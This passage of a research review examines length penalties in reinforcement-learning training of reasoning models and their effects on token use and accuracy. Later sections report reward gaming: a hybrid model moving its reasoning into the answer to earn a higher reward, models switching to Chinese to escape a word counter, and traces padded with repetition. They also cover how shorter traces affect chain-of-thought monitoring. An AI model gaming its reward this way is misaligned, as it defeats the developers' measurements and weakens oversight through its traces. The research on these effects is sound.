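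As R1-Zero's responses grew longer, the model reconsidered its own steps more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was discovering better ways to reason. But when Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero's base model, it already wrote "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, though the responses with these checks were not necessarily more accurate. At least part of the added length therefore came from R1-Zero doing more of what the base model already did, and not all of it was useful.

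Other models trained to give right answers have not become much more verbose. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model averaged 466 tokens on MATH-500, and every version trained with reinforcement learning averaged between 433 and 557. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters became shorter during training. Many of their early attempts were long and repetitive and hit the token limit before reaching an answer, so shorter reasoning may have helped them finish. A reward that ignores length allows responses to grow, but whether they do depends on the starting model, the questions, the algorithm and the token limit.

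### Copying long traces

Developers train many reasoning models by distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate text written by a larger one, the teacher. DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from R1, including the R1-Distill-7B in the table above. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that students can pick up the teacher's unnecessary reasoning along with its skill. The distilled models examined in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) used more tokens per correct answer than the models they were made from.

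Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of example reasoning traces, preferring ones that included reflection and verification. Human annotators and another model rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, mainly because users found it more engaging. DeepSeek also added brief worked answers to very simple sums, such as 5 + 4, to keep those responses short. Some of the length of R1's reasoning therefore came from a decision about style. The later reward doesn't explain that length, and changing the reward wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

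Zhai and colleagues argue that a student model inherits a tendency to reason without limit because its teacher learned from a reward that ignores length. This argument fails because the theorem it depends on fails. The reasoning traces a student copies all end, and it learns from them when to end its own.

Imitation can make reasoning shorter as well as longer. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on full traces wrote an average of 189 tokens on GSM8K problems, while those trained on traces pruned to 70% of their length wrote 134, or 29% fewer. Models copy style just as closely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the rate at which a model went back on its own steps fell from 11.9 to 0.27 times per thousand tokens after it was trained on traces with a rate of 0.23.

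Shortening the reasoning of a model that already reasons at length may be harder. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that training such a model on short traces left the length of its reasoning unchanged. The decision to stop made up only 0.34% of what the training measured, and the rest was ordinary reasoning that looked much the same in long and short traces. Giving the stopping point more weight shortened the output, but accuracy fell roughly in proportion. If a teacher model's long reasoning passes to its students this easily and is this hard to remove afterwards, a cost term would help most in the teacher's training, before other models are trained on its traces.

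## Training experiments: how much reasoning a length penalty removes

Researchers have trained models with many versions of the cost term, nearly all of them length penalties that count tokens. These penalties shorten reasoning by very different amounts. One model with 7 billion parameters used 16% fewer tokens on competition mathematics, and 83% fewer on school word problems under a stronger setting of the same penalty. The reduction depends on which answers the penalty applies to and on how the training algorithm processes the reward, which matters more than early researchers expected.

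### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same question during training. The table shows their scores based on the outcome alone, and then with a plain penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens. The advantage is each answer's reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
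|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | +0.50 | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1 | +0.50 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | 0 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.70 |

Training without the length penalty reinforces short and long right answers equally. The penalty makes training reinforce short right answers most and discourage long wrong answers most.

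A larger penalty can reinforce a wrong answer more than a right one. At 0.4 per thousand tokens, the long right answer scores −1.4 and the short wrong one −1.2. Both are above the group's average of −1.5, so training makes both more likely, but it favours the short wrong one more strongly. When all four answers are wrong, any plain penalty, however small, favours the shortest, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers to questions it can't yet solve.

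### The first designs

De Sabbata and colleagues took their reward straight from the value of computation. A reasoning trace earns

log(probability of the right answer with the trace) − log(probability without it) − γ × tokens

with γ set to 0.1. Ten more tokens are therefore worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the right answer by at least 2.7. Because the formula uses logarithms, a rise from 1% to 2.7% counts as much as a rise from 30% to 81%, so progress on a hard question earns more than it would under a plain penalty.

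The model wrote four reasoning traces for each question, and the researchers trained it to imitate the ones that scored above average, repeating this five times. For comparison they used STaR, a similar procedure that selects traces only by whether the answer is right. On four sets of questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, the length penalty cut average output from 223 tokens to 171 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 215 to 146 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

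The smaller model shortened its reasoning more on easy questions (44%) than on hard ones (26%), as it should according to the theory. The larger model shortened both by 31%, so it learned to write less but not to cut more on easy questions. Neither had much to cut, since a 200-token trace is far shorter than a reasoning model's.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a length penalty to a commercial reasoning model, as Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe. Their length reward depends on where an answer falls between the shortest and longest in its group:

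0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Training multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward. It can raise or lower the total for a right answer, but it never raises the total for a wrong one. In the four-answer example, the length rewards are 0.5 and −0.07 for the right answers, and 0 and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The penalty slowed learning at the start, so the team trained the model without it first and switched it on later.

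*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this design also encourages wrong answers to be shorter, which a model might exploit by giving brief answers whether or not they are right. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by penalising right answers only. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

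1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the right answers to the same question. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, so even a very long right answer scores higher than a wrong one. With α at 0.2, the two right answers in the example score 0.95 and 0.85.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were trained for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With a moderate penalty, the larger model used 65% fewer tokens on the school problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Token use fell by 37% on MATH-500 and 16% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with accuracy losses of 2.2 and 3.3 points. Raising α, which sets the strength of the penalty, to 0.2 increased the token reductions to 83% on GSM8K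 and 27% on AIME.

Percentages understate the savings on hard problems, because electricity use depends on the number of tokens. The original model wrote about 13,000 tokens per AIME problem and 4,000 per MATH-500 problem, so the moderate penalty removed roughly 2,100 tokens from an AIME answer and 1,500 from a MATH-500 answer.

Much of the removed text was backtracking. Arora and Zanette counted phrases such as "wait" and "on second thought" in the larger model's MATH-500 answers, and found an average of 19.1 before training and 8.9 after training with the smallest penalty (α = 0.05). Phrases that signal a new approach, such as "another way", hardly changed with that penalty but fell by about two thirds with the largest one (α = 0.4).

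The penalty caused only part of the shortening. With α set to zero, answers to MATH-500 and AIME problems still became shorter, because the training software divided each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does. This division presumably shortened answers overall because the models were right often enough. After it was removed, training without a penalty left the length unchanged. The savings above are relative to the original model, so they include this effect.

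Arora and Zanette also prove that the best policy under their reward gives the shortest right answer to every question and loses no accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can learn to assign any probability to any answer. A model facing a new question has to search for the answer, which may be why the trained models lost some accuracy.

### A budget in the prompt

A developer who sets α fixes the trade-off for every user. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a budget in the prompt, such as "Think for 2000 tokens." A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus

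α × |tokens requested − tokens written|

with α at 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore deducts 0.3. The deduction is the same in both directions, so a model that needs only 500 tokens loses reward unless it pads its answer to 2,000.

A second version, L1-Max, sets the budget as an upper limit. A right answer earns a reward of 0.5 + α × (tokens requested − tokens written), kept between 0 and 1. If α is still 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.5 for using exactly the budget and 0.8 for finishing 1,000 tokens under it. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 at about 1,700 tokens under budget.

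On mathematics, the model's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. L1-Max, which treats the budget as a ceiling, was as accurate as the same starting model trained without a budget, and often used up to 50% fewer tokens than the exact version. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver also used the technique to train a commercial model, with about 300 steps of the exact version followed by about 100 of the ceiling version, and budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

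L1 also provides a measured curve of accuracy against length, which decision theory could not. When the requested length was between 512 and 3,600 tokens, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length added the same number of points. If accuracy is a + b ln(n) after n tokens, the next token adds about b/n, and a reasoner penalized λ per token should stop when n reaches b/λ. Doubling the penalty then halves the best length, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 90%. In the earlier example with geometrically falling returns, a tenfold increase cut it by only 38%. If L1's curve is typical, the amount of reasoning removed depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

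### How sensitive training is to the penalty's size

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, tested this directly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each prompt stated how many points a right answer was worth, from one to five, and the reward was

1 if right, 0 if wrong − (λ ÷ points) × tokens

The model was supposed to reason longer when more points were at stake. With the per-token penalty λ at 0.0001, its traces became shorter and its accuracy rose, but trace length did not vary with the points. With λ at 0.001, a right answer worth one point cancels the penalty on only 1,000 tokens. Trace length then varied with the points within a narrow range, but traces shrank to fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test and accuracy fell significantly.

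Part of the explanation may lie in GRPO, which they used without modification. Arora and Zanette show that its division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty altogether. Suppose every answer to a question is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

(α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3

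or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. The longest has −1.73. An α of 0.01 therefore pushes as hard for brevity on that question as an α of 0.4. When they trained with this division and an α of only 0.05, response length dropped quickly and accuracy dropped sharply with it. They left the division out of their main experiments.

In the points experiment, the same cancellation would remove the effect of the points on any question the model always got right. The model would still learn to be brief on those questions, but not to vary its length with the number of points at stake.

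Kleinman and colleagues avoid choosing λ by measuring length against the model's own average. The prompt gives an effort level between 20% and 100%, and a right answer earns 1 only if its length is below

effort × 2.5 × average length of the right answers to that question

Any other answer scores 0. At 40% effort, the length limit is the model's current average length, so it falls as the model learns to answer more briefly. Over 1,000 training steps, length declined roughly as a power law, while accuracy rose at effort levels of 70% and above.

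Relative measures of this kind make training more stable, but λ no longer sets a fixed penalty per token or per unit of electricity. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses the same reward whether the extra length is 100 tokens or 5,000. Kleinman and colleagues accept value minus λ times tokens as the right measure of a model's worth to its user. They object only to training on it directly, because a fixed λ penalizes complex tasks too heavily. They instead train with the relative limit and afterwards choose the effort level that minimizes the error rate plus λ times tokens. The price of electricity could then determine how the model is used without appearing in its training reward.

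### Truncation and the training algorithm

The simplest length penalty gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, only the short right answer in the four-answer example earns a reward, and training discourages the 6,000-token right answer as much as the two wrong ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a 2026 comparison of training methods, also tests a softer version, which adds a penalty that grows gradually once an answer passes a lower threshold.

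Truncation had a reputation for damaging accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trace the damage to the training algorithm instead, and make three repairs:

- *Normalisation.* With a limit of 4,000 tokens, many promising answers score zero, and the rewards within a group vary more than they do with a limit of 16,000. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation then distorts the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions recovered about 3 points on AIME at roughly the same length.
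- *Clipping.* GRPO ignores an update that would change a token's probability too much at once. The tokens this affected, about 1% of the total, included many such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A higher ceiling on increases let the model go on learning when to use them.
- *Choice of questions.* At the start, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of them, and these easy questions drew the model towards answers far below the limit. The repaired method discards both kinds and samples others.

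The results were much better than those of the early designs. Across five mathematics tests, the average answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation shrank from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and average accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. On AIME, its answers shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230 with accuracy almost unchanged.

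The penalty probably did not cause the gain in accuracy. The starting models had learned by imitating R1, and DLER then trained them with reinforcement learning on 40,000 competition-level problems, which could have improved them even without a length penalty. The main results do not include a run with the same training and no penalty, so they cannot separate the penalty's effect from the training's. They do show that answers 69% to 77% shorter than the original model's can also be more accurate.

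Liu and colleagues then kept the repairs but replaced truncation with more elaborate penalties, including L1-Max. All gave similar combinations of length and accuracy. Some produced shorter answers and others more accurate ones, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Training with truncation also needs less compute, because the software can end each practice attempt at the limit, whereas the other penalties need the full answer.

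### Easy questions, hard questions and wrong answers

A fixed limit treats a sum and an olympiad problem alike. Several designs therefore relax the penalty on questions that the model often gets wrong, using its success rate during training as a measure of difficulty. Xiang and colleagues' Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* sets it out, gives each answer

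1 if right, 0 if wrong − β × length × share of the group that is right

The length penalty scales with the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct. It applies in full if every answer is correct and is halved if half of them are. With 16 answers per question, the share counts as one sixteenth even if no answer is correct.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies its penalty on right answers by 1 − e^(−αδ), where δ is the number of right answers in the group. If α were 0.2, the penalty would be 18% of its full size in a group with one right answer and 96% in a group with sixteen. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) instead uses a threshold, applying the length reward only to questions the model usually gets right. The model's answers became significantly shorter, and its accuracy stayed close to the original.

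Adjusting the length limit for difficulty can bring only a modest gain once the rest of the training works well. A variant of DLER lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on questions the model solves more than half the time. Another 150 steps of training with this variant cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer by about 10%, from 2,405 tokens to 2,167. Average accuracy changed little, although the model lost 1.7 points on AIME.

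Other safeguards control how quickly responses get shorter. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one system, Light-R1, that limits the reward for shortening correct answers so that length doesn't drop sharply early in training, and another that adjusts the length penalty as accuracy changes.

Researchers disagree more about whether to reward brevity in wrong answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity only in right answers with rewarding it in all answers. Rewarding it only in right answers gave higher accuracy and notably shorter output. When short wrong answers also earned a bonus, their reward came close to that of long right answers, which weakened the pressure to shorten the right ones.

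But exempting wrong answers from the length penalty can use a lot of compute. In the *Residual Advantage* run described earlier, a penalty on right answers left the wrong ones near the maximum length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* reports a similar problem in a failed attempt to reproduce GFPO, a method that samples 16 answers to each question and trains on only the 8 shortest. Output grew longer than it did with no length control, possibly because the model never learned from its long failures.

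These findings are compatible if the harm comes from rewarding short wrong answers rather than from penalising long ones. Like *Kimi k1.5*, *ERR+* (August 2026) penalises long wrong answers without giving short ones a bonus. A wrong answer loses reward if it is longer than its group's average and gains nothing if it is shorter. The method also caps the effect of extreme lengths, so that one answer running to the token limit doesn't obscure the differences among the rest. However, a short wrong answer still scores higher than a long one, so when every answer to a question is wrong, training still favours the shorter ones.

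Truncation seems to shorten long wrong answers without a separate rule for them. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers averaged 736 steps before DLER and 131 afterwards, while its right answers went from 245 to 108. At the average number of tokens per step, wrong answers fell from about 25,000 tokens to 3,900, and right answers from about 8,300 to 3,100. Most of the saving came from questions the model got wrong both before and after DLER.

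### A side-by-side comparison

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the starting models, problems and algorithms differ. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* holds most of these constant. It trains one 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on mathematics with no penalty, and then with Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP, and a third method, DRPO, each at varying strengths. It repeats the unpenalised and ALP training on two other models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and on programming problems.

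DRPO doesn't subtract anything. It gives each right answer a weight of

e^((1 − length ÷ maximum length) ÷ λ)

and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens and λ at 1, the two right answers in the four-answer example would have weights of 56% and 44%. Training reinforces both, however long they are. Here a smaller λ favours brevity more strongly, the reverse of its usual effect.

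All three methods produced a similar pattern on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with average length, peaked at a medium length, and then levelled off or fell. This agrees with DLER's finding that the choice of penalty matters less than how much it shortens the reasoning.

In the most favourable case, a moderate penalty shortened responses and improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with an average of about 6,600 tokens under ALP, and 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. This comparison is more informative than DLER's because both versions had the same reinforcement learning. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, both models' accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6%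 for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger.

The researchers asked each model the same question many times and recorded its most common answer. As reasoning got longer, that answer kept getting more accurate, even after the accuracy of individual attempts had levelled off. Individual accuracy stopped improving because the attempts varied more widely around the most common answer. A middling length is therefore best for a user who asks once, but a system that samples many attempts and takes the most common answer can still gain from longer reasoning.

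### Larger models and other tasks

Most of these experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the services that consume most of the electricity run much larger ones. The few results that allow a comparison suggest that larger or stronger models have less to save:

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens saved | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | 1.5 billion | 77% | +5.0 points |
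| DLER | 7 billion | 69% | +1.7 points |
| DLER, stronger model | 8 billion | 54% | none |
| e1 | 1.5 billion | 71% | none |
| e1 | 7 billion | 67% | none |
| e1 | 14 billion | 52% | none |
| e1 | 32 billion | 50% | none |

The e1 figures are savings at the effort level where each model matches its original accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's best score on MATH-500 was 3 points below its original score, so its figure excludes that test. The stronger model trained with DLER was Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano. It had a looser limit of 6,000 tokens, which probably explains part of its smaller saving. Its average accuracy held steady, but it lost 2.9 points on AIME. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the public training problems, which were too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest of the training changes, scaled down, to the original model, which reduced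 the saving to 46%.

Even a 50% saving would be substantial for a large commercial model. But the evidence for the trend comes from two sets of experiments, both mainly on mathematics, and developers may already have trained their latest models to be brief.

Mathematics also suits these experiments unusually well because a program can check the answers. Results in other subjects are mixed. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect plot holes in stories, with a penalty that rose to 0.5 at the maximum length, and the model's performance and efficiency both improved. According to the paper, such a penalty would probably be harder to balance for long-form writing, where the output is meant to be long.

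Models trained to reason briefly on mathematics also reason more briefly on other subjects, but sometimes do worse on them. After training on mathematics alone, the main e1 model did better on law-school admission questions with fewer tokens, but worse on graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions. Length control is also less precise outside mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck found that L1 missed the requested length by 20% to 40% on other subjects, mostly when they asked for long answers to questions that needed little reasoning.

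A penalty on an AI agent's own tokens doesn't cover the tools the agent uses, so it could save tokens by handing work to a tool that uses more electricity. De Sabbata and colleagues, who did not test agents, suggest that the reward also penalize tool use.

Almost none of these studies measured electricity. The DLER experiments come closest because they timed the models on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The 7-billion-parameter model's average time per AIME answer fell from 93 seconds to 24, a drop of 75%, while its tokens fell by 76%.

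The same experiments show how a developer might use the time saved. The original model needed 16 attempts at each problem, taking 221 seconds, to find at least one right answer to 83% of them. The shortened model reached the same level with 256 attempts in 85 seconds. Based on the average length of each model's attempts, the shortened model generated about 830,000 tokens per problem, nearly four times the original's 210,000, in 61% less time. Whether it used more or less electricity depends on the chip's power draw, which the experiment did not record.

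## Training experiments: what a length penalty can damage

A length penalty can harm a model even when its average accuracy holds steady. Accuracy losses tend to occur on problems that need long reasoning. The penalty can also remove useful steps along with useless ones, shift work to places where the penalty doesn't count it, and make the reasoning trace less informative about how the model reached its answer.

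### Problems that need long reasoning

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose among listed options, such as approving or denying a request, and to give each option a probability. When a model is unsure, it first writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The reward was the improvement in the probabilities after reasoning, minus 0.0001 for every token beyond a set budget.

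They tested the models on questions like those in training and on DecisionPivot, a set of problems that often need several steps of calculation. Most of these come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and a model scores only if it gets both right. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Tokens per trace, ordinary questions | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Pair accuracy, DecisionPivot |
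|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

On ordinary questions, the tightest budget cut the traces by 55% without reducing accuracy. A developer who tested only those questions would have missed the 7.5-point loss on DecisionPivot.

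Zhuang and colleagues also grouped the DecisionPivot problems by the length of the trace the model had written before this training. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points where the earlier traces were shorter than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where they had 2,048 to 4,095. With a budget of 3,072 tokens, the loss in the long group was 4.2 points. The grouping may exaggerate the losses, because the long group contains only traces that happened to finish before the limit, and a second attempt at the same problems might have run out of tokens even without a penalty. But this can't explain why the 2,048-token budget did more harm than the larger one.

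Long traces don't always contain useful work. Before the penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model hit the token limit on 54% of DecisionPivot problems, often because it was repeating itself. Training with the penalty ended many of these loops and raised accuracy on those problems by 7.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 3.4 points with the looser budget on problems where the model had written long traces and finished them.

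The penalty made nearly every trace finish even when the researchers replaced the reward for better probabilities with random noise. A model that reliably finishes therefore may not have learned when it has reasoned enough.

### Relaxing the penalty on hard questions

A fixed penalty per token takes the most reward from the questions that need the most tokens. The usual remedy is to scale the penalty by the model's success rate on each question, so hard questions are penalized less. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) does this with its Adaptive Length Penalty and reports that the trained models become brief on familiar problems and stay thorough on hard ones. *PACE* (2026) uses the same idea. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also applies the full penalty to any response that reaches the maximum length without finishing, so that the lighter penalty on hard questions doesn't encourage endless traces.

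Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, compared fixed and scaled penalties on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Unlike many such studies, theirs also trained the model without a penalty. The results on AIME 2025 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 25.0% | 11,202 |
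| Fixed penalty | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| Penalty scaled by success rate | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The fixed penalty cancelled the whole gain from training. The scaled penalty kept that gain and used 14% fewer tokens than training without a penalty. Its accuracy was also 1.5 points higher, but that difference is too small to mean much on a test of only 30 problems.

Scaling the penalty reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. With a stronger starting model, the scaled penalty cut token use by 24%, but the model scored 29.8%, compared with 30.8% without a penalty. When Peng and colleagues raised the overall strength of the scaled penalty from 0.2 to 0.5, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 24.9% to 23.1%. Adaptive methods can also shorten responses to hard problems substantially. In *ExpThink* (2026), responses to the easiest problems in MATH-500 shrank by 79.8% and those to the hardest by 65.4%.

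Scaling the penalty by the model's success rate also weakens its link to electricity use. A token uses at least as much electricity on a hard question as on an easy one, but a question the model gets right a quarter of the time receives only a quarter of the penalty. This is equivalent to applying the full penalty and valuing a right answer to that question four times as much. That may be a sensible way to value hard questions, but it isn't based on the energy they use.

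Encouraging longer reasoning on hard questions can backfire. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a length-based reward that pushed an 8-billion-parameter model towards longer traces when its accuracy was low. The model padded its traces with repetition instead of learning to solve the problems, so the researchers had to add a penalty for repeated phrases.

### Useful steps and useless ones

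A length penalty on the whole reasoning trace is a single number, so training discourages the step that solved the problem as much as the padding around it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this credit confounding in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*.

Some reasoning steps contribute much more to a correct answer than others. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning traces into chunks of about 350 tokens and measured how much each chunk raised the model's probability of answering correctly. They then deleted single chunks from 570 correct traces and had the model rewrite the rest. Deleting a high-value chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for a low-value chunk from a similar position.

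The damage also depends on which kinds of steps the penalty removes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares pairs of traces that follow the same plan at different lengths. In reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Checking a result distinguished the more successful traces, but restating a point didn't. A penalty that removes both equally therefore loses some accuracy unnecessarily.

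Li and colleagues' remedy is to put most of the penalty on low-value chunks. Their fairest comparison is with an otherwise identical version that spreads the same penalty evenly. Across six tests, the even version averaged 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens, and the targeted version averaged 46.5% with 4,367. Targeting therefore saved another 21% of the tokens at about the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, however, the targeted version scored 2.1 points lower, so targeting alone does not protect accuracy on the hardest problems.

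This measure of value has the same hindsight problem as the redundancy figures, because a check that finds no mistake may count as low-value even if it was worth making at the time.

Jiang and colleagues penalise length without scoring each step. When a correct answer is longer than the shortest correct answer to the same question, they penalise only tokens past that shorter length, and only those where the model was especially unsure what to write next. Such tokens, like "wait" or "maybe", often begin another round of checking. On four mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 6,467 tokens to 3,048, while its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. Much of the gain in accuracy could come from the extra training, since Laser, an earlier method that judges the length of the whole answer, reached 68.2% with 3,794 tokens.

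### When guessing pays

A strong enough penalty can make guessing more rewarding than reasoning. Suppose a question has four options, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a right answer from 25% to 90%. If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty is a fixed amount per token, an immediate guess earns more on average once the penalty exceeds 0.13 points per thousand tokens.

Limiting the total penalty prevents this. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with α at 0.2, a right answer always gets a reward of at least 0.8. The average reward is then at least 0.72 for reasoning and at most 0.25 for guessing.

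Of these experiments, the one by Peng and colleagues came closest to producing guessing. They used ordinary GRPO with a plain length penalty on correct answers. On the school math problems in GSM8K, one model's average answer fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. The shorter answers averaged about 170 words and still contained some working, so "hurried reasoning" describes them better than "guessing".

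The penalty did much less harm on the harder MATH-500, where it shortened answers by 34% and lowered accuracy by one point. A plain penalty can therefore reduce accuracy more on easy questions than on hard ones.

A model should be most likely to guess when it only has to pick an option, as in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. Even there, reasoning traces shorter than 16 tokens rose only from 1% to 3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's training attempts. To discourage empty reasoning, the researchers gave no reward to traces that ended within eight tokens.

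### Work the penalty doesn't count

If a penalty counts only the reasoning section, a model can get a higher reward by reasoning outside that section. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) document this in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* for hybrid models, which choose between reasoning first and answering directly. Some developers train these models by rewarding a correct direct answer more than a correct answer that follows reasoning. The training software classifies an answer as direct if the response begins by closing the reasoning section.

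After the first stage of training, one such model's "direct" answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its answers with reasoning. The model had moved its reasoning into the visible answer, where it still wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" but earned the higher reward.

Gan and colleagues address this by limiting direct answers to twice the average length of the final solutions the model writes after reasoning about the same question. A direct answer over the limit gets the lowest possible reward, even if it is right. With this limit, direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens, compared with 4,076 to 6,549 under an earlier method that used one limit for every question.

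Many length penalties already count all output tokens, which removes the incentive to move reasoning into the answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) goes further on open-ended tasks by penalising visible answers that are too long or that grow without a matching increase in reasoning.

The unit that a length penalty counts can also create a loophole. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the counter presumably missed most of the text, which counting tokens would have prevented.

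Models might shift computation in other ways, though these are inferences from how token penalties work. Besides handing work to tools, an agent could start several copies of itself, and a penalty on one trace would not count the other copies' work. Only some designs could shift reasoning into hidden states, the numbers a model passes between its layers. An ordinary model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can't do much more thinking without writing more. A model that can loop through its layers several times before writing a token could think more without writing more, and a token count would not include those loops.

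*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested ways of compressing the text that a model receives. Stronger compression often made the model's reasoning longer, apparently because the evidence it needed was missing or harder to find, and this offset part of the saving from the shorter input. The experiment involved no penalty, so the models weren't exploiting a reward.

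### What a reader can learn from the trace

People and monitoring programs read reasoning traces to find out why a model gave an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether length penalties make this harder. They trained three models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of penalty: a fixed limit, L1's budget in the prompt, and Kimi's comparison within a group. They used three different budgets for L1, so each model was trained in five ways, making 15 cases in total.

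Their first test was whether a trace helps another model predict the reasoning model's answer in a similar case. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, accuracy has improved by 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. L1 shortened one model's traces by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's penalty shortened another model's traces by 65% and raised that model's score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so a shorter trace isn't always less informative.

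Most of the decline happened because the models' answers became less consistent. In one test about diabetes, the original model based its answers on glucose, and its traces showed this. After training, the traces still listed glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. No trace, however long, could have made those answers predictable. Because the comparison is with the original models, training on mathematics, rather than the length penalty, may have caused some of the inconsistency.

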